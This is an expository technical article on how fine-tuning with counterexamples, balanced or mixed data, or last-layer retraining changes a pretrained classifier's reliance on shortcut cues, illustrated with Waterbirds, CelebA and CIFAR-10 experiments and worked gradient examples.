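# Overriding a Pretrained Classifier's Learned Decision Rules by Fine-Tuning on Small Out-of-Distribution Data

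## What it means to change a classifier's decision rule

An image classifier takes a picture and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as "landbird" or "waterbird". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculations that use many adjustable numbers called weights. The feature extractor, which contains every layer except the last, turns the picture into a list of numbers called features. For each label, the final linear layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The network predicts the label with the highest score. Text classifiers have the same two parts but take a sentence or a pair of sentences instead of a picture.

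Training adjusts a classifier's weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that grows as the predictions depart from the correct labels. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic version of fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training from the pretrained weights on new data. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. In last-layer retraining, the developer freezes the feature extractor and fits only a new final linear layer.

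Changing a classifier's decision rule means changing which input attributes its predictions depend on, and how they depend on them, while keeping the same set of labels. A developer might want this if, for example, a bird classifier identifies birds from the scenery behind them. Developers also fine-tune to add labels or a new task, so that the bird classifier also handles mammals. Others are satisfied with how the classifier works and only want fewer mistakes, in which case more photographs of the same kind are enough.

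Here, a classifier's decision rule changes while its set of labels stays fixed. This is harder to observe than the addition of a new label, which is visible in the output. The classifier gives the same kinds of answers before and after the change, and the two versions may agree on almost every ordinary photograph, because ordinary datasets contain few inputs for which the old and new rules lead to different labels.

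### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars always appear in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these images correctly: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars), or by location. As long as the test images follow the same pattern, all three rules score equally well, so test results can't show which one a classifier has learned.

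A small three-layer network trained on this dataset did very well on new images of the same kind. When the stars and moons were moved to other positions, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned to classify them by location. Randomising their sizes would have exposed a pixel-counting rule in the same way. The choice of network also mattered. In this network, every pixel has its own connections. A convolutional network could not have learned the location rule, because it applies the same small filters all over the image.

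The training images do not favour shape as the right answer. Most people's preference for it comes from outside the data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of classifying birds by habitat, where the background is the relevant attribute and the plumage is the distraction. Fine-tuning data must therefore supply the information about the intended rule that the original data lacked.

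A shortcut is a rule that works on the training distribution but fails once an accidental correlation breaks. The attribute it relies on is the cue (location, for the stars and moons), and the attribute that defines the label is the core feature (shape). The survey distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which exists only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Some spurious correlations come from the world, since waterbirds do spend more time near water. Others come from how someone collected the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) states that there is no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature and proposes one based on how a model performs when two features conflict.

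Practical cases are more serious than the stars and moons example. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and worst-group accuracy

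Much of the research on replacing shortcuts uses a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted each one onto a new background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl got the label "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". In the training set, about 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. The result is Waterbirds, with 4,795 training images in four groups:

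| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

*Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) assigns these four sizes to the groups in reverse order, which would make landbirds on water the rarest. But Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, give waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images, and the fully labelled table in *Mind the GAP* (2024) shows the same.

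A classifier that read only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%, and the other 240 wrong. Average accuracy barely reflects this failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and cue. For this classifier, it would be 0%. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on the worst group.

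The same network was 100% accurate on the training images in every group, including the 240 birds on the wrong background. So a classifier can fit the exceptions, presumably by memorising them, while still using the shortcut, and only new images can show whether the rule has changed. For this reason, the test set has each kind of bird split evenly between the two backgrounds, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each.

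In these experiments, "pretrained" could refer to either of two stages. The ResNet-50 was first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned on Waterbirds, where it learned the labels from biased data. The second stage produces the classifier whose rule needs replacing, and any corrective fine-tuning comes after it.

CelebA raises the same problem with unedited photographs of celebrities. The labels are blond and dark hair, the cue is gender, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The cue is reliable only for men, since about 98% of them have dark hair while only about a quarter of the women are blond. For text, Sagawa and colleagues used MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" are a cue for contradiction because the people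 who wrote the contradicting sentences used them often.

A good worst-group score on one of these datasets is weak evidence that a method will do well on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared published results across datasets and found only a mild correlation between methods' scores on Waterbirds and CelebA. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

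Waterbirds also illustrates the data a developer might use for correction. Out-of-distribution data here means examples with the same labels in which the cue no longer predicts the label as it did in pretraining. A counterexample is an image whose cue was associated with the other label in pretraining, such as a gull in a bamboo forest. A cue-free example leaves the cue out, as when Kirichenko and colleagues placed the birds on plain grey. In a balanced set, every combination of label and cue is equally common, so half the images in a balanced version of Waterbirds would be counterexamples. The Waterbirds test set is not balanced in this sense because it has far more landbirds than waterbirds, although the background doesn't predict the label.

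A counterexample and a cue-free example can differ by only a few pixels. In an experiment in *Stable but Wrong* (2026), the cue was a small patch tied to the label "automobile" in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The counterexamples were pictures from other classes with the patch added and their true labels kept. The matched cue-free examples were the same pictures with the same labels but no patch, so any difference between the effects of the two kinds of data must come from the cue.

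### A rule as a set of invariances

Worst-group accuracy measures how much a shortcut hurts performance, but it doesn't define the classifier's decision rule. Lubana and colleagues offer a definition, which they needed to ask whether a path without loss barriers can connect the weights of two classifiers with different rules.

They treat each image as the product of a process with a list of hidden settings z₁, z₂, …, zₘ, one for each attribute: the shape of the object, the background and so on. Changing one setting while leaving the rest alone produces a counterfactual image, for instance the same bird in front of different scenery. Write L(D) for the model's loss on a dataset D, and L(D; zᵢ = α) for its loss after someone has changed setting i to the value α in every image. The model is invariant to attribute i if

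L(D) = the average of L(D; zᵢ = α) over all values α.

A model is invariant to an attribute if randomising that attribute does not raise its loss. The model's rule is the set of attributes to which it is invariant, and two models share a rule if their sets are the same. Lubana and colleagues call such models mechanistically similar. They also prove that testing attributes one at a time is enough. A model that is invariant to the background and to the lighting separately is also invariant to changes in both at once, and a model that fails either test cannot be invariant to the combination.

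This definition is useful because it separates a classifier's rule from its accuracy. Two classifiers that both rely only on the bird share a rule, even if one is less accurate.

Defining a decision rule as the set of attributes that affect a classifier's predictions is coarse, because it ignores the strength and direction of each effect. It treats a classifier that relies slightly on the background the same as one that relies on it heavily or one that predicts the opposite of what the background suggests. In practice, the size of the effect matters at least as much as its existence, and researchers measure it. Applying the definition also requires knowing which attribute to vary and being able to vary it without changing the others, which is easy for a pasted background and hard for the gender of a face. This difficulty is a large part of why so much of the evidence comes from artificial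 cues.

### Four test sets

Lubana and colleagues turned the definition into a practical test by adding cues to existing datasets. In their version of CIFAR-10, the cue is a three-by-three-pixel box whose position indicates the class. They tested each network on four versions of the test images. The first keeps the box in its usual place for the class. The second removes it. The third puts it in a random place, so that it usually indicates a wrong class. The fourth keeps the box in place but swaps the picture underneath for one of another class, such as a cat for a plane. On this last set, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the class indicated by the box, so a lower score is better.

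These are the results one would expect from three kinds of classifier, each of which has learned its own rule well:

| Test images | Uses only the cue | Uses only the core feature | Uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue kept | High | High | High |
| Cue removed | Near chance | High | High |
| Cue randomised | Near chance | High | Lower than with the cue removed |
| Image randomised, cue kept | High | Near chance | Above chance, often high |

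The last two columns are identical when the cue is removed. A developer who tests only on cue-free images can therefore rule out a classifier that relies only on the cue, but cannot tell whether a classifier has stopped using the cue or still uses it when it is present.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that, on Waterbirds, a network's score for each label is close to the sum of the scores it gives the bird alone and the background alone. The "waterbird" score minus the "landbird" score is therefore approximately b + c, where b is the bird's contribution and c is the background's. On a plain grey background, c is close to zero, so the prediction depends on whether b is positive or negative, however heavily the network weights real backgrounds. When a waterbird is shown on land, b is positive and c is negative, so the network is right only if b is larger than the size of c, which depends on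 how heavily it weights the background.

Their measurements fit this account closely. They trained three networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% and 100% of the training images. On test images of birds against a grey background, the networks had worst-group accuracies of 94.7%, 93.7% and 94%. With real scenery behind the birds, they scored 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%, a gap of more than 50 points that the grey test does not reveal.

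The same thing can happen after fine-tuning. Lubana and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the box in 60% of the images, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without the box. On box-free test images, ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate gave 75.7% accuracy, slightly better than the 74.1% from a method they designed to break the dependence on the box. But when the box was in a random place, accuracy was only 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 73.4% after their method. When they swapped the picture and kept the box, the ordinarily fine-tuned network followed the box 83.4% of the time. The other network did so 8.75% of the time, which is about chance for ten classes.

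For comparison, they also trained a network from scratch on just the 2,500 box-free images. It scored about 47% whether the box was in its usual place, in a random place or absent, and 9.69% when the picture was swapped. The network had cleanly learned the core-feature rule, but it was a mediocre classifier. A developer who fine-tunes wants the intended rule without losing what pretraining achieved.

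Low worst-group accuracy does not by itself show that a network relies on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained another network only on birds against grey, so it could not learn to link a background to either label during that training. Its worst-group accuracy on birds against real scenery was 75.2%, barely above the 73.8% of the network trained on the 95% version. Perhaps unfamiliar scenery makes the birds harder to recognize. One could check by testing the network on the same birds against both water and land. A learned link between water and waterbirds should reduce accuracy mainly where bird and background disagree, while a general difficulty with scenery should reduce it on both backgrounds.

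Tests on real photographs need similar precautions. *Noise or Signal* (2020) describes test sets made from nine broad ImageNet classes by changing the background while keeping the object in place. In one set, each object gets a background from another image of the same class, and in another it gets a random background. The drop in accuracy from the first set to the second measures how much a classifier depends on the background. Using the original photographs as the baseline would confound this measurement, because cutting and pasting leaves traces that can also lower accuracy. In the same paper, networks trained on backgrounds alone classified the original photographs with 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

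Text is harder to edit cleanly, since removing a word often changes what the sentence means. *UNMASK* (2026) begins with a check that needs no editing. It takes existing examples that contain the cue but whose true label contradicts it, and measures how often the classifier still predicts the cue's label. It then compares this rate with how often the classifier predicts the same label when the cue is absent. A significantly higher rate when the cue is present suggests a shortcut but does not prove one, because sentences with the cue may differ from the rest in other ways. *UNMASK* therefore uses the comparison to choose which cues to put through the more demanding test on edited sentences.

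## What the new examples must contain

Fine-tuning changes a weight only if some example produces a gradient on it, meaning that a small change in the weight would change the loss on that example. So whether a new dataset can weaken a shortcut depends on what its examples contain as well as how many there are. We can work this out by hand for a classifier with two weights.

### A classifier with two weights

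Suppose each picture comes down to two numbers. The core feature x is +1 for the shape of a waterbird and −1 for the shape of a landbird. The cue a is +1 for a water background, −1 for land and 0 for plain grey. The classifier computes the score s = w·x + v·a, where w is the core weight and v is the shortcut weight, and it predicts "waterbird" if s is positive. The label y is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The logistic loss, a standard choice for two labels, is

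L = log(1 + e^(−ys)).

Let p = 1/(1 + e^(ys)), which is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label. Differentiating the loss gives

∂L/∂w = −p·y·x and ∂L/∂v = −p·y·a.

Each training step moves the weights against their gradients. With a step size of 1, a step adds p·y·x to the core weight and p·y·a to the shortcut weight. A cue-free example has a = 0, so it leaves the shortcut weight unchanged, however wrong the classifier is. In a counterexample the cue points away from the label, so y·a = −1 and the shortcut weight falls by p.

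A classifier with w = 1 and v = 4 relies mostly on the background. If it is trained on a picture of a waterbird on land, with (x, a) = (1, −1) and y = +1, the score is −3 and p is about 0.95, so one step changes the weights (w, v) to about (1.95, 3.05). A second step on the same picture brings them to (2.70, 2.30). The core weight is now larger than the background weight, so the classifier gets the picture right. A landbird on water would have produced the same steps.

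When the original classifier trains on the same bird on grey, (1, 0), the score is 1, which is already correct, and p is only 0.27. The first step raises the core weight to 1.27, and each later step raises it by less. The shortcut weight stays at 4, and the core weight needs 54 steps to pass it.

A stronger shortcut widens this difference. If v starts at 6, counterexamples still need only three steps, but cue-free examples need about 400. A stronger shortcut makes the mistake on a counterexample more confident, so the correction is larger. It has no effect on the score of a cue-free example, where p shrinks almost exponentially as the core weight grows.

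### Why balance matters

Training on counterexamples alone has a drawback if it goes on long enough. The table shows how the two weights (w, v) change during training on three kinds of data. For the balanced set, each step averages the gradients from one waterbird on land and one on water.

| Steps | Counterexamples only | Balanced set | Cue-free only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
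| 2 | (2.70, 2.30) | (1.93, 3.09) | (1.49, 4) |
| 10 | (3.92, 1.08) | (3.45, 1.62) | (2.48, 4) |
| 1,000 | (6.30, −1.30) | (6.97, 0.07) | (6.91, 4) |

With counterexamples only, the shortcut weight turns negative at step 76 and keeps falling. The classifier now treats land as evidence for a waterbird, because every waterbird in the fine-tuning data stood on land. Clear pictures do not reveal this reversed shortcut, because w + v stays at 5 and a waterbird on water still scores 5. But if the bird is partly hidden, so that x is 0.1, its score on water after 1,000 steps is 0.63 − 1.30 = −0.67, and the classifier labels it a landbird.

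In the balanced set, the average change in the shortcut weight per step is

½ · [1/(1 + e^(w+v)) − 1/(1 + e^(w−v))].

This has the opposite sign to v, so the weight moves towards zero from either side. Training is slower because only half the pictures are counterexamples, and the core weight takes four steps instead of two to overtake the shortcut weight. Balanced data are also the usual choice for last-layer retraining.

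### From two weights to a network

The cue-free column illustrates a more general result. In *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*, Xue, Yang and colleagues (2023) considered a linear model with a constant term, trained by gradient descent on the squared error. They proved that if the cue is absent from all the fine-tuning data, the weight on the cue stays at its pretrained value, regardless of the number of examples or the length of training. Each update to the weights is a sum of the training inputs, scaled by the model's errors on them, so if the cue's entry is zero in every input, it is also zero in every update.

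Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024) restated this result as a lemma in *LEVI* and concluded from it that a model can end up with both shortcuts if the fine-tuning data lack the old cue but contain a new one. In their example, a pretrained model recognises ducks partly by the background, and the fine-tuning photographs show mostly white ducks. The fine-tuned model may then use both the background and the colour white.

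The proof relies on several assumptions that real training often violates. It assumes training without weight decay, which many developers use and which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including weights that receive no gradient. It also assumes that the absence of the cue corresponds to exactly zero, which is easy to arrange in a table of numbers but hard to guarantee inside a network. Most importantly, it assumes that the cue has its own weight.

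Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a linear network with one more layer. A matrix B turns the input into features, and a final layer combines the features into a score. Fine-tuning changes B only along directions that occur in the training data, so the features of an input orthogonal to all of them stay the same. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) proves a matching result for a linear feature extractor trained with a softmax output, which extends the logistic model to many labels. Fine-tuning also changes the final layer, which is applied to every input, so the cue's effect on the score changes even though its features stay fixed.

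This movement can strengthen the shortcut. Suppose the two-weight classifier computes a single feature, x + 4a, and multiplies it by a final weight of 1. On the cue-free waterbird, one step of size 1 raises both the final weight and the feature's weight on x to 1.27. The weight on a stays at 4, but the cue's effect on the score rises from 4 to 1.27 × 4 ≈ 5.1. The core feature gains relative to the cue but needs roughly 300,000 steps to catch up, compared with 54 before. If the shape and the background each had a separate feature and final weight, the cue's effect would again stay fixed. The outcome therefore depends on how far the two attributes share features, which nobody can tell from the dataset.

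Xue and colleagues tested their result on a ResNet-18, which they trained to sort pictures into two groups, one with tigers and tulips and the other with leopards and tractors. They then fine-tuned it on tigers and leopards only. After 400 passes through the data, it still put about 80% of the tulips in the right group. In other runs, they replaced the right half of some of the tiger and leopard pictures with half a tulip, so that tulips appeared equally often with both labels. Accuracy on tulips fell to chance, while accuracy on tractors, which were absent from the fine-tuning data, stayed fairly high. The approximate prediction therefore holds in a deep network, which mostly keeps its learned response to features missing from the new data and loses its response to features that appear there without any link to the label. The test is only an analogy for a background or a patch, though, because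 tulips are whole objects and the original labels made them legitimate evidence.

### Why the core feature lags behind

In the two-weight example, both weights respond equally fast to a picture that shows both attributes, but in a deep network some attributes are easier to learn than others. One way to analyse this is with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. For the two-weight classifier, the kernel of two pictures is x·x′ + a·a′. It is zero for a picture of a bird on grey and a picture of a background with no bird, which restates the orthogonality result.

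*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) splits a network's output into the eigenfunctions of its neural tangent kernel, patterns that the network learns independently of one another. If the kernel stays constant during training, the remaining error along pattern i shrinks as e^(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate, t is the training time and λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue takes a tenth of the time to learn. For linear networks and data that fall into clusters, Lim and colleagues proved that patterns aligned with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. In a biased dataset, most images belong to clusters in which the cue matches the label, so the network learns the shortcut first.

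The large clusters also keep more influence after training. When the cluster centres are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on a cluster that contains a share π of the data has size π/(σ² + π), where σ² is the variance within clusters. Suppose two large clusters hold 47.5% of the images each and two small ones hold 2.5% each. With σ² = 0.1, the weights are 0.83 for the large clusters and 0.20 for the small ones. With σ² = 0.001, they are 1.00 and 0.96, so the imbalance almost disappears when the images within a cluster are nearly identical. Real photographs vary a lot, which may be one reason a few exceptions in the training set do so little to correct the rule.

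Evidence from real networks agrees with this account but is weaker. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Lim and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-18 and measured how well different labellings of the images aligned with the kernel's top eigenfunctions. The labelling based on the shortcut aligned better than the true labels. But they had chosen this labelling by inspecting the network's own predictions, so some agreement was likely from the start. In a simpler test on handwritten digits with a patch in the corner, alignment rose as the patch grew from one pixel to seven by seven.

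The kernel account treats the patterns as independent, so it leaves out competition between them. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a two-layer network in which the core feature and the shortcut interact. The core feature is whether two inputs are equal or different. It determines the correct label but can't be read from either input alone. The shortcut is a third input that usually matches the label, and the network learns it first. Once the network uses the shortcut to classify most examples confidently, the probability p from the worked example is close to zero on them, and they produce almost no gradient for the core feature. If counterexamples are rare enough, accuracy on them tends to zero, even with enough data for the network to have learned the correct rule had the shortcut been absent.

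A larger share of counterexamples reduces this suppression. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that, in a simplified version with one neuron and no core feature, the strength of the shortcut settles at √log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of counterexamples. This is 1.72 at a share of 5% and falls to zero as the share approaches one half, which is consistent with the balanced column in the table. In their simulations of the full network, the core feature became stronger than the shortcut when the share was large enough, but the shortcut did not vanish.

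Both analyses describe training from scratch on biased data, so they apply to fine-tuning only indirectly. But they suggest that ordinary extra data achieve little because the shortcut already classifies most of those pictures correctly, leaving little error to learn from.

### The patch on the automobiles

The most direct test of the two-weight prediction is the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Stable but Wrong*, which compared counterexamples with cue-free copies of the same pictures. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on clean images, then continued training with a faint four-by-four-pixel patch in the lower right corner of every automobile image. They chose the patch's brightness so that the network would depend strongly on it without completely losing the ability to recognise automobiles.

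Their measure, shortcut sensitivity, is the share of predictions that change when the patch is added to a picture. On 9,000 test images from the other nine classes, it was 0.335 for the biased network and 0.012 for the network before training on patched pictures. The biased network also recognised only 48.3% of automobiles, presumably because it had learned to rely on the patch.

The correction sets contained 10, 50 or 200 images. About half were clean automobiles, and the rest came from other classes, with the patch in the counterexample condition and without it in the matched control. A further control used a random sample of the same size. Each update ran for five passes and mixed in 5,000 images of ordinary training data per pass, along with a penalty that discouraged large changes in the network's outputs. The researchers repeated every update three times on each of five separately trained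 networks. These are the reductions in shortcut sensitivity:

| Images in the correction set | Counterexamples | Same images, no patch | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

The researchers chose the 50-image set in advance as the main comparison. At that size, counterexamples cut sensitivity from 0.335 to about 0.101. Their advantage over the matched control was 0.146 and appeared in all five networks. Accuracy on automobiles rose to 80.5%, although the clean automobiles in the set, which the control also contained, may explain part of that rise.

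Cue-free control images reduced sensitivity somewhat, which is unexpected under the simplest version of the orthogonality result. But 200 of them did no better than 10, and the same was true of random images. The reduction therefore probably came mostly from something all the conditions shared, such as the 5,000 ordinary images per pass, rather than from the correction sets. Only the counterexamples reduced sensitivity more as their number grew, and even 200 of them left it at about 0.06, five times that of the clean network.

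The researchers also applied the same updates to the clean networks, to see whether the correction would harm a classifier that didn't need it. No run lost more than one percentage point of overall accuracy. The experiment is small, with one dataset, one kind of network and one artificial patch. The researchers also had the advantage of knowing the cue, because they had added the patch themselves, and they could add it to any picture.

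### When counterexamples are missing

Outside such experiments, a developer may know the cue but have no counterexamples. In ImageNet, for instance, many photographs of lighters show a flame, and hardly any other class has images with flames. Xue and colleagues proposed making substitutes by blending photographs of lighters with flames into photographs from all the other classes and keeping the other classes' labels, so that flames no longer indicate a lighter.

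They tried this on a ResNet-50 that relied on flames to recognise lighters and on collars to recognise Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog. They fine-tuned the whole network for five passes and compared mixing with fine-tuning on images without the cue. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| | Lighter, no flame | Lighter with flame | Ridgeback, no collar | Ridgeback with collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
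| Before fine-tuning | 13.9 | 76.9 | 27.4 | 70.2 |
| Cue-free images | 26.4 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 66.8 |
| Mixed images | 30.3 | 61.2 | 38.2 | 72.0 |

For the ridgebacks, fine-tuning on cue-free images left the accuracy gap between dogs with and without collars at about 43 points, much as the linear theory predicts. For the lighters, it narrowed the gap from 63 points to 17, mostly because accuracy on lighters with flames fell sharply. Mixing gave the best accuracy on cue-free pictures in both classes. But its gap for lighters was 31 points, wider than after cue-free fine-tuning, so the higher accuracy does not prove that the network relied less on flames.

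Mixing helped more in an extreme case with text. Xue and colleagues trained a toxic-comment classifier after removing every non-toxic comment that mentioned Black people, and its worst-group accuracy was 17.9%. They then averaged the features of toxic comments that mentioned Black people into those of other comments, including non-toxic ones, which created stand-ins for the missing group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 62.8%, compared with 21.8% when they trained on the available comments without mixing.

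Xue and colleagues also try to prove that mixing drives the shortcut weight to zero in their linear model, but the proof has a gap. It mixes every picture in the same proportion, so the cue is equally strong in all of them, and the model cannot separate the cue's effect from the constant term's. The formula in the proof then divides by zero, and gradient descent would generally leave part of the old weight. The cue has to vary from picture to picture without being correlated with the label, as it does in a balanced set.

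New examples are harder to construct when nobody has identified the cue. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses the classifier to find it. A generative image model edits a photograph until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher, who may be a person, then compares the two versions and judges whether the attribute that defines the label has changed. If it hasn't, the edit must have altered something else the classifier relies on, so the edited picture is added to the training data with its original label. The classifier is then retrained and the process repeats. For example, an edit meant to darken a blond woman's hair may produce a blond man instead. This shows that the classifier links hair colour to gender, and it provides an example of blond men, the rarest group in CelebA.

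Bender and colleagues report better results than competing methods on five datasets, including one of microscope images from an industrial laboratory. Their method requires the teacher to know the core feature instead of the cue, so the teacher has to recognise a blond person whatever else has changed. A person can do this for a few pictures but hardly for thousands, so for large experiments Bender and colleagues also use an artificial teacher, such as a second classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. A developer who already had such a classifier would have much less need to correct the first one.

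## Retraining only the last layer

A developer who has a balanced set can use it with the least computation by fitting a new final layer and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This works only if the features already contain the information needed for the intended rule, and Kirichenko and colleagues argue that they often do. On their account, a network that classifies birds by the background has usually learned to represent the birds as well, but its final layer gives the bird features too little weight.

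Part of their evidence is the gap described earlier. After training only on matching backgrounds, a network scored 38.4% on the worst group with real scenery and 94% with grey backgrounds. They got a similar result when they reversed the task, making the network name the background with the bird as the cue. Worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary test images and 92.7% on backgrounds with no bird.

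### Decoding the core feature

Testing on images without the cue gives only indirect evidence about the features, because the empty space where the cue would be can itself resemble one value of the cue. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore examined the features directly, using a dataset called Dominoes in which each image is two pictures stacked vertically. The cue is the top picture, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom picture determines the label, and depending on which of the three versions of the dataset is used, it shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

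They trained a small network from random weights on data in which the cue matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the images. Then they froze the network and fitted a logistic regression to its features on a balanced set. If the regression succeeds, the core feature is decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the existing features gives the right label.

At 100% correlation, all the networks relied only on the top digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The label could still be decoded with high accuracy when the bottom picture was a digit or a piece of clothing. At 95% and 99%, it could be decoded in all three versions, almost as well as if the network had trained without the cue.

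Decoding can also succeed by luck, since features learned for one task often help with another. To test for this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone and fitted a last layer to the full images. Accuracy was 92.5% for the bottom digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. With a perfect correlation, only the digit version clearly beat this baseline, at 99%. The clothing result therefore doesn't show that the network had learned anything about clothes. Decoding failed for vehicles, with accuracy not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

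Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the core feature is decodable unless the cue correlates perfectly with the label and the core feature is much harder to learn than the cue. Last-layer retraining fails in that case, as with the vehicles.

In a related test with coloured digits in five classes, accuracy after retraining fell even before the correlation between colour and class became perfect. When 95% of the training images had the usual colour for their class, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%. At 99.5% it rose from zero to 80.4%, and at 100% from zero to 77.3%. A network trained with no link between colour and class scored 94.5%.

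The two-attribute example from the previous section shows why decodability limits what retraining the last layer can do. Suppose the extractor computes only the feature x + 4a, where x is the bird's shape and a is the background. This feature is 5 for a waterbird on water, −3 for a waterbird on land, 3 for a landbird on water and −5 for a landbird on land. A final layer with one weight and one threshold cannot separate the waterbirds from the landbirds using these values. If the extractor also computes a as a separate feature, weights of 1 and −4 cancel the background and leave x.

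### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues call their method Deep Feature Reweighting. It has five steps:

1. Train the network on the biased data in the ordinary way. Then freeze the feature extractor and discard the final layer.
2. Take a set of held-out examples, which the extractor did not see in training and for which both the label and the cue are known. Run each one through the extractor and save its features, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
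3. Keep every example in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a new final layer to this balanced subset by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

With two labels, step 4 finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·f(xᵢ) + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|,

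where f(xᵢ) is the list of features for example i. The first sum is the logistic loss from the two-weight classifier. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, and λ sets its strength. To choose λ, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer on half of the held-out data and tested it on the other half.

The penalty matters because a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, while the balanced Waterbirds subset has only about 500 images. Many weightings fit so few images perfectly, and some of them would still use the background. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging also helped on CelebA, where a single fit reached 85% and the average of three reached 88.6%.

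The table gives results on four benchmarks, in per cent. The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the cue is whether the comment mentions a group such as women, Muslims or Black people.

| | Worst group before | Worst group after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
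| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Mean accuracy fell in every case, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. The mean weights each group by its share of the biased training data, so on Waterbirds, birds on the matching background carry about 95% of the weight. A classifier that stops using the background loses a cue that works on those images.

Sagawa and colleagues' method, group DRO, trains the whole network with extra weight on whichever group currently has the highest loss. It requires the cue to be labeled in every training example. Its worst-group accuracies on the four benchmarks were 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%, about the same as those from retraining the last layer except on MultiNLI, where group DRO was three points better. Retraining the last layer takes much less computation. Once Kirichenko and colleagues had saved the features, it took only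 minutes on one graphics processor, even for 1.2 million images.

### Why the examples should be new and balanced

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried reusing a balanced subset of the training data for the last layer. In a further variant, they removed the rare groups from the extractor's training data and used them only for the last layer. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
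|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Reused training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Training data, with rare groups kept from the extractor | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |

On CelebA, the final classifier was more than eight points better when the extractor had been trained without images of blond men than when it had been trained with them. The likely reason is memorisation, as with the 240 Waterbirds images on the wrong background. The features of a memorised example differ from those of a new example in the same group, so a last layer fitted to memorised examples works less well on new ones. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the Waterbirds features and found this shift for reused images but not for held-out ones.

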